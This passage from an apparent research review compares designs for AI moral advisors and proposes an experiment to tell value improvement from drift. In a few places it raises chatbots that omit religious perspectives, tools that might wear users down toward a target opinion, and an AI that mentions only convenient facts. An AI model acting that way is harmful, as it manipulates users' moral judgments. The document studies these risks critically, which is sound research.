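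*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of 695 Americans, one in March 2025 and one in September. People who prayed and attended religious services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The association held after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics, but it is modest, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how often people sought such advice.

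The main explanation seems to be that religious people ask for more moral advice in general. Zheng and colleagues measured how often participants consulted 13 other sources, excluding religious ones. This frequency statistically accounted for 81% of the association in the first survey and 66% in the second. Religious participants were also more likely to see chatbots as trusted moral authorities, which explained some of the rest. They more often believed that moral questions have objective answers, but this belief explained almost none of the association, so there is little sign that it leads people to consult AI.

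The survey's format may have inflated these figures. Participants reported how often they prayed, attended services and sought advice on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", so someone who tends to choose high numbers would look both more religious and more reliant on advice. When participants instead rated how religious they were, the correlations were lower (0.21 and 0.27). A survey taken at a single moment also can't show that religion causes people to consult AI. Duke Fuqua's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes experiments that test cause and effect, but they concerned recommendations for things like dental treatments, not moral advice.

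Zheng and colleagues conclude that AI supplements religious people's other advisers rather than replacing them. In the second survey, religious practice was more strongly linked to asking AI among people with better access to other sources of advice. But this pattern did not appear when they used participants' own ratings of how religious they were. Only a study that followed people over time could show whether someone who starts asking a chatbot gradually stops asking their priest.

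The chatbots themselves may encourage this. David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, told Axios that AI systems suggest discussing life's challenges with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with clergy (*AI stumbles on questions of faith*, 2026). His research consortium calls such gaps "omissive bias" (The Wild Hunt, *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions*). An AI that always mentioned religion would have the opposite problem. For a religious user, either habit could change which considerations they encounter while deciding, and so make the outcome depend on the path the conversation took.

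*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions in which some people said that talking to an AI helped them step back from their first emotional reaction to a dilemma. Others rejected AI as a source on what Islam permits. Distrust may only partly protect people's moral judgments from AI's influence. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice.

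### Following the same people for months

None of these studies measured people's values before and after months of AI use. Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations, Zheng and colleagues surveyed different people each time, and Qiu and colleagues tracked individual users' topics but not their opinions. The persuasion experiments by Teng and by Lyu followed up with the same people, but only two weeks later. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found clear long-term benefits for wellbeing, but people's values can change even if their wellbeing doesn't.

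To run such a study, researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. This would let them randomly assign people to different versions of the chatbot without needing access to an AI company's systems. Participants could answer questions at the start and again six months later about moral issues, including some they had never raised with the chatbot. If answers were as stable over six months as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found over a week, 1,000 people in each group would be enough to detect an average shift of about a tenth of a standard deviation. To test for convergence, researchers would also have to compare the spread of answers in each group.

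## Designs for moral advisors and what each counts as success

A trial that followed people for months could show how much their values had changed, but researchers would still have to decide whether the change was good. Designers of moral advisors have to make the same decision in advance. Their designs differ in what they hold fixed and what they try to change.

| Design | Holds fixed | Tries to change |
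|---|---|---|
| Advisor that applies the user's principles | The principles the user states | Choices that don't fit them |
| Generalist advisor | A range of rival moral views | Which views the user has considered |
| Socratic assistant | Standards of good reasoning | How the user reasons, and possibly their values |
| Moderating tool | The middle of an opinion scale, as the target | How extreme the user's opinion is |
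| CONSIDER | An opposing view, written before the argument begins | How well the user understands the disagreement |

### Applying the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose software that would gather the relevant facts and rank a user's options by how well they meet moral criteria the user supplies. For example, it could help someone who cares about the environment but doesn't know which bin to put a paper cup in, because they don't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. Many people couldn't state a moral theory, so the advisor could also ask them about particular situations and work out rules from their answers.

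Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor resembles Firth's ideal observer, except that it applies each user's own values instead of a single standard for everyone. They would add a few limits, chosen with the help of moral experts, such as never recommending killing or stealing. Within those limits, the advisor would serve Catholics and utilitarians alike.

The user's principles may still change. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a utilitarian whose advisor tells them to give half their income to charity. The user might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and adopt a milder theory. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as progress towards reflective equilibrium. But a user who just wanted to keep their money would make the same change as one who had found a real flaw in utilitarianism. The advisor could then store the milder principles and give easier advice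 next time. A user who objected to every demanding recommendation might therefore end up with principles that required nothing of them.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. Lang's advisor keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to be. Suppose it advises an aspiring vegetarian to decline a host's meat dish, and the user replies that they no longer want to be vegetarian. The advisor may have misunderstood the user from the start, or the user may have changed their mind or be making excuses. If the advisor always holds users to their starting values, it will miss real changes of mind, but if it accepts every revision, it will also accept excuses.

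Lang proposes that the advisor reason with the user. It asks what has changed, and demands more explanation when the change is sudden and large. If the answer is unclear, it leaves its models as they are. This is a sensible check on drift, but it puts most of the burden on people who change. Lang considers an aspiring eugenicist and replies that the advisor would also question users whose values stayed the same, which should leave them better off if bad values tend not to survive self-examination. However, a eugenicist with consistent values might pass this questioning easily.

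### Personal advice or general advice

Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, objects to personalisation itself because a personalised advisor would extrapolate conservatively from the user's existing commitments, leaving less room for moral development. Suppose a woman who has put her career first for twenty years asks whether to take a job abroad while her father is dying. An advisor built on her past choices will probably tell her to go, even though this decision may be the one that makes her rethink her priorities. Leuenberger prefers a generalist advisor that exposes users to rival views.

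Leuenberger was responding to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) that deciding what to do is more personal than deciding what to believe. If Paris is west of Prague, everyone should believe it. Moral considerations don't fit together as neatly as facts do, which leaves more for each person to decide. A personalised advisor that predicts a person's decision from earlier ones does that deciding for them, even though it is tailored to them. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Queloz develops Leuenberger's argument but finds fundamental limits in generalist advisors too.

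One reply to Leuenberger is that a generalist may impose its maker's outlook on all its users. Lang criticises advisors with a built-in creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, as "static proselytizers" that would promote the same doctrine however much the user changed. Leuenberger's generalist would present several views, so this criticism applies to it less directly, but its maker would still choose which views to include and how well to argue for each. The maker's influence may also be hard to trace. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, and asks whether the developers' ethical judgments played a part.

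Personalised advisors would therefore tend to entrench each user's starting values, whereas a slanted generalist would make its users converge on values that suit its maker. Personalisation may also hide political problems. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz warns that it could lead people to treat injustices as personal projects. For example, an advisor might help an overworked nurse become more patient when the problem is that the hospital employs too few nurses.

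A designer could combine the two approaches. Lang points out that general remarks about autonomy do not much help someone deciding on a parent's care, but this is mostly a reason for the advisor to know about the parent. The advisor could remember that the father lives alone and has fallen twice, and still present rival views about what his daughter owes him.

### Questions that users answer for themselves

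Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020 that would supply facts and question users without starting from any set of moral values. It would ask users what they mean by a word, why they think their best reason is the best, or whether they have noticed that two of their claims contradict each other. Lang doubts that such an assistant could be completely open about values, since something must determine which questions it asks.

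Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, defend the Socratic design by contrasting two ways of learning. A friend can tell you that it is raining, or point to the window so that you see for yourself and don't have to trust the friend. The paper uses "authority machine" for an advisor whose users simply follow its advice, and "inspiration machine" for one that prompts users to work things out.

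Advice can instruct or inspire whether it is phrased as a question or a statement. "Are you sure you want to order the steak?" may be an instruction to have the vegan pizza, while a plain statement can inspire users who pause to judge whether it is true. The advisor must therefore seem worth listening to, but not so authoritative that users stop thinking.

For Landes and colleagues, success means that users become more motivated to do what is right for its own sake, and understand why it is right. They ask what would happen if the advisor stopped working. Someone who had only followed its advice would be no better off without it, just as drivers who rely on a navigation app learn their way around less well. Researchers can test this by taking the AI away and posing a new problem. But the test doesn't show whether a person's values are good, since a fanatic may understand a doctrine thoroughly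 and sacrifice much for it.

People may also treat an AI as an authority even when it gives them reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested how people respond to advice on everyday choices between helping others and suiting themselves. In the first of three studies, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found AI advice equally persuasive. In the second, an AI first gave participants either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice, and its later recommendations swayed both groups equally.

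In the third study, the AI supported its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, though absurd ones may have been less persuasive. Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people accept each piece of advice if it seems good enough. Some participants who received no reasons may have thought of good ones themselves, so the equal effects don't prove that nobody was reasoning. But they suggest that adding an explanation isn't enough to turn an authority machine into an inspiration machine.

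### Moderation, understanding and the goal problem

Some researchers have built chatbots to move people towards the middle of an opinion scale. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite examples by Walter (2025) and by Hruschka and Appel (2026). Bringing opinions closer together may help a parliament compromise, but people with moderate opinions can still despise each other. The middle of a scale is also no more likely to be right than any other point. For example, on a scale from keeping slavery to abolishing it, the midpoint would be wrong.

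A move from 7 to 4 on the scale also doesn't show whether someone reconsidered or just got tired, which is part of what Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call the "goal problem". Designers have to say what a tool should achieve and why that is the right goal, or they will end up optimising whatever is easy to measure. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for producing that move might get one that reasons well or one that wears people down.

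CONSIDER's goal is for users to understand their own values and where these conflict with someone else's. Mill's defence of disagreement, on which the design is based, adds that the opposing view may turn out to be wholly or partly true. The prototype works in five stages:

1. The user picks a topic, such as abortion or immigration, and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. An AI asks what they believe, why, and how strongly. It then writes a summary for them to correct.
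3. A separate AI uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including the opponent's values, claims and non-negotiable commitments.
4. Another AI argues from this profile and tries to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or values.
5. Further AIs analyse the conversation and show the user where the two sides agreed, which moral considerations came up, and how much intellectual humility the user showed.

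The profile gives the opponent a stable position. Without it, the AI might drift towards the user's view or argue the opposite of whatever the user said. CONSIDER also doesn't count weaker conviction as an improvement.

But understanding is also hard to measure. The humility analysis measures how much users acknowledge uncertainty, so users could score badly because they have good reasons to be certain, or score well because they have merely learned to say "I may be wrong." A better test might be to have users write the other side's case and let people on that side judge it.

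Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also warn that the argument could harden users' views or become a contest. People who use the tool repeatedly might adopt the AI's wording of their beliefs as their own. The confirmation step is a partial safeguard, but a user can approve a summary because it sounds better than anything they would have written.

### One user and three kinds of success

Imagine that Ruth strongly agrees (7 out of 7) that her country should admit fewer immigrants. A neighbour asks her to sign a petition against a hostel for asylum seekers. Ruth says she worries most about the wages of low-paid workers.

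An advisor that applies Ruth's principles finds that asylum seekers in her country are not allowed to work, so closing the hostel would not help wages. Ruth decides not to sign. Her opinion stays at 7, but the advisor has succeeded because her choice now fits the principle she gave.

A moderating tool instead talks to Ruth about the benefits of immigration until she rates her agreement at 4. She signs anyway because she doesn't want to upset her neighbour. The tool has succeeded because her opinion is now in the middle of the scale.

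CONSIDER argues that Ruth's country owes safety to people fleeing a war. Ruth stays at 7 and signs, but she realises during the argument that wages were never her main reason. She thinks a country should put its own citizens first, even when this costs them money. CONSIDER has succeeded because she now knows what she and her opponent disagree about. If she is right about herself, the first advisor applied a principle that she didn't hold.

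One conversation could also satisfy all three designers if Ruth moved to 4, refused to sign, and explained both sides well. An AI that mentioned only convenient facts could produce the same result, and none of the three measures would detect the omissions.

### What people have actually tried

The moderating tools have the most direct evidence, because researchers have measured whether they produce the intended change. CONSIDER is a working prototype that sixteen experts tried in February 2026, and their seminar produced the list of risks. But nobody has yet run a controlled experiment on whether CONSIDER clarifies people's values.

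Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor is still mainly a proposal, although apps that find restaurants serving humanely raised meat already do a small part of what it would do. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a version built from several language models. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a personalised model that would learn from a user's writing and track their changing values, but they say it is still uncertain whether this is feasible.

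Lara and Deckers's assistant is also a proposal. Google DeepMind's seven-minute reflection experiment tested something similar, but mainly measured the quality of the discussion that followed. The inspiration machine is more a standard for judging designs than a design itself.

A classroom system comes closest to testing Leuenberger's preference for rival views, though it was not built for that purpose. In Seo, Jang and colleagues' *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), 45 science and engineering undergraduates met in groups for about 75 minutes to discuss the effects of new technology. They were joined by an AI moderator and several AI participants with different ethical outlooks. Seo and colleagues report that the sessions helped students take other perspectives and notice ethical issues. Students could improve at both without changing their values.

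Few of these studies could show what repeated advice does to a person. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, military cadets received fixed recommendations from a machine on one kind of trade-off. The paper calls for longer studies to find out whether people eventually adopt an advisor's moral outlook.

### An experiment that could separate improvement from drift

Researchers could compare all these designs by the same measures, whatever each one was built to achieve. Suppose they chose the question of what adults owe their ageing parents. The experiment could run as follows:

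1. Participants rate six similar cases and say how certain they are. They also read descriptions of ways their view might change, each with a reason, and say whether each change would be an improvement or a mistake.
2. Researchers randomly assign each participant one design of advisor. The participant then discusses one case every two weeks, in random sequence.
3. Four of the sessions use models from two companies. With each model, the participant hears the considerations in one order in one session and in the reverse order in another. A fifth session repeats one of these four combinations exactly. In the sixth, the participant writes about the case without AI.
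4. Participants rate each case again straight after discussing it. Three months after the last session, they rate all six again without AI, along with some new ones.
5. They then look at their original answers and say whether their views have improved.

The AI would start every session with no memory of the others. Using different cases in random order would reduce the influence of participants' own memories. Researchers could also analyse everyone's first session separately to see whether the results were the same.

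Order effects are easier to detect when each person has several sessions. If ratings fluctuate as much as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, and the fluctuations on different cases are independent, detecting an average effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 530 people per design. With only one session each, it would take about 2,100.

Including two identical sessions also helps when order affects people in different ways. If half the participants favour whatever they hear first and the other half favour whatever they hear last, the average effect of order will be zero. Researchers can still detect the effect by checking whether a participant's changes differ more between sessions with opposite orders than between the two identical sessions.

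Because the cases are invented, researchers can also withdraw a fact that a participant gave as a reason, such as a father's six falls, and see whether the participant's rating moves back. Another group could receive recommendations without reasons, as in the third study by Landes and colleagues. If that group's views moved just as far, deference would become a more likely explanation for the change.

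| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The change depends on the order or the model | Path dependence, and probably drift |
| The change remains after the only reason for it has gone | Drift |
| The change has disappeared three months later | A temporary effect of the conversation |
| The position stays the same but certainty rises | Entrenchment |
| The change follows its reasons, lasts, carries over to new cases, appears with every order and model, and has the participant's approval both before and after | Improvement by the participant's own standards |

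Some participants will change in a way that was not on the original list. People who gave similar starting answers but have not yet talked to an AI could then judge the change in place of the participant's earlier self. They should see the reasons for the change as well as the new position, since few people would approve of giving up a view without knowing why.

A lasting change would be hardest to interpret if participants had called it a mistake beforehand and an improvement afterwards. Either a good argument or Carlsmith's egoist novel could produce this pattern, and the philosophical tests for manipulation don't settle such cases. Researchers should therefore count them separately, not as improvements or drift.
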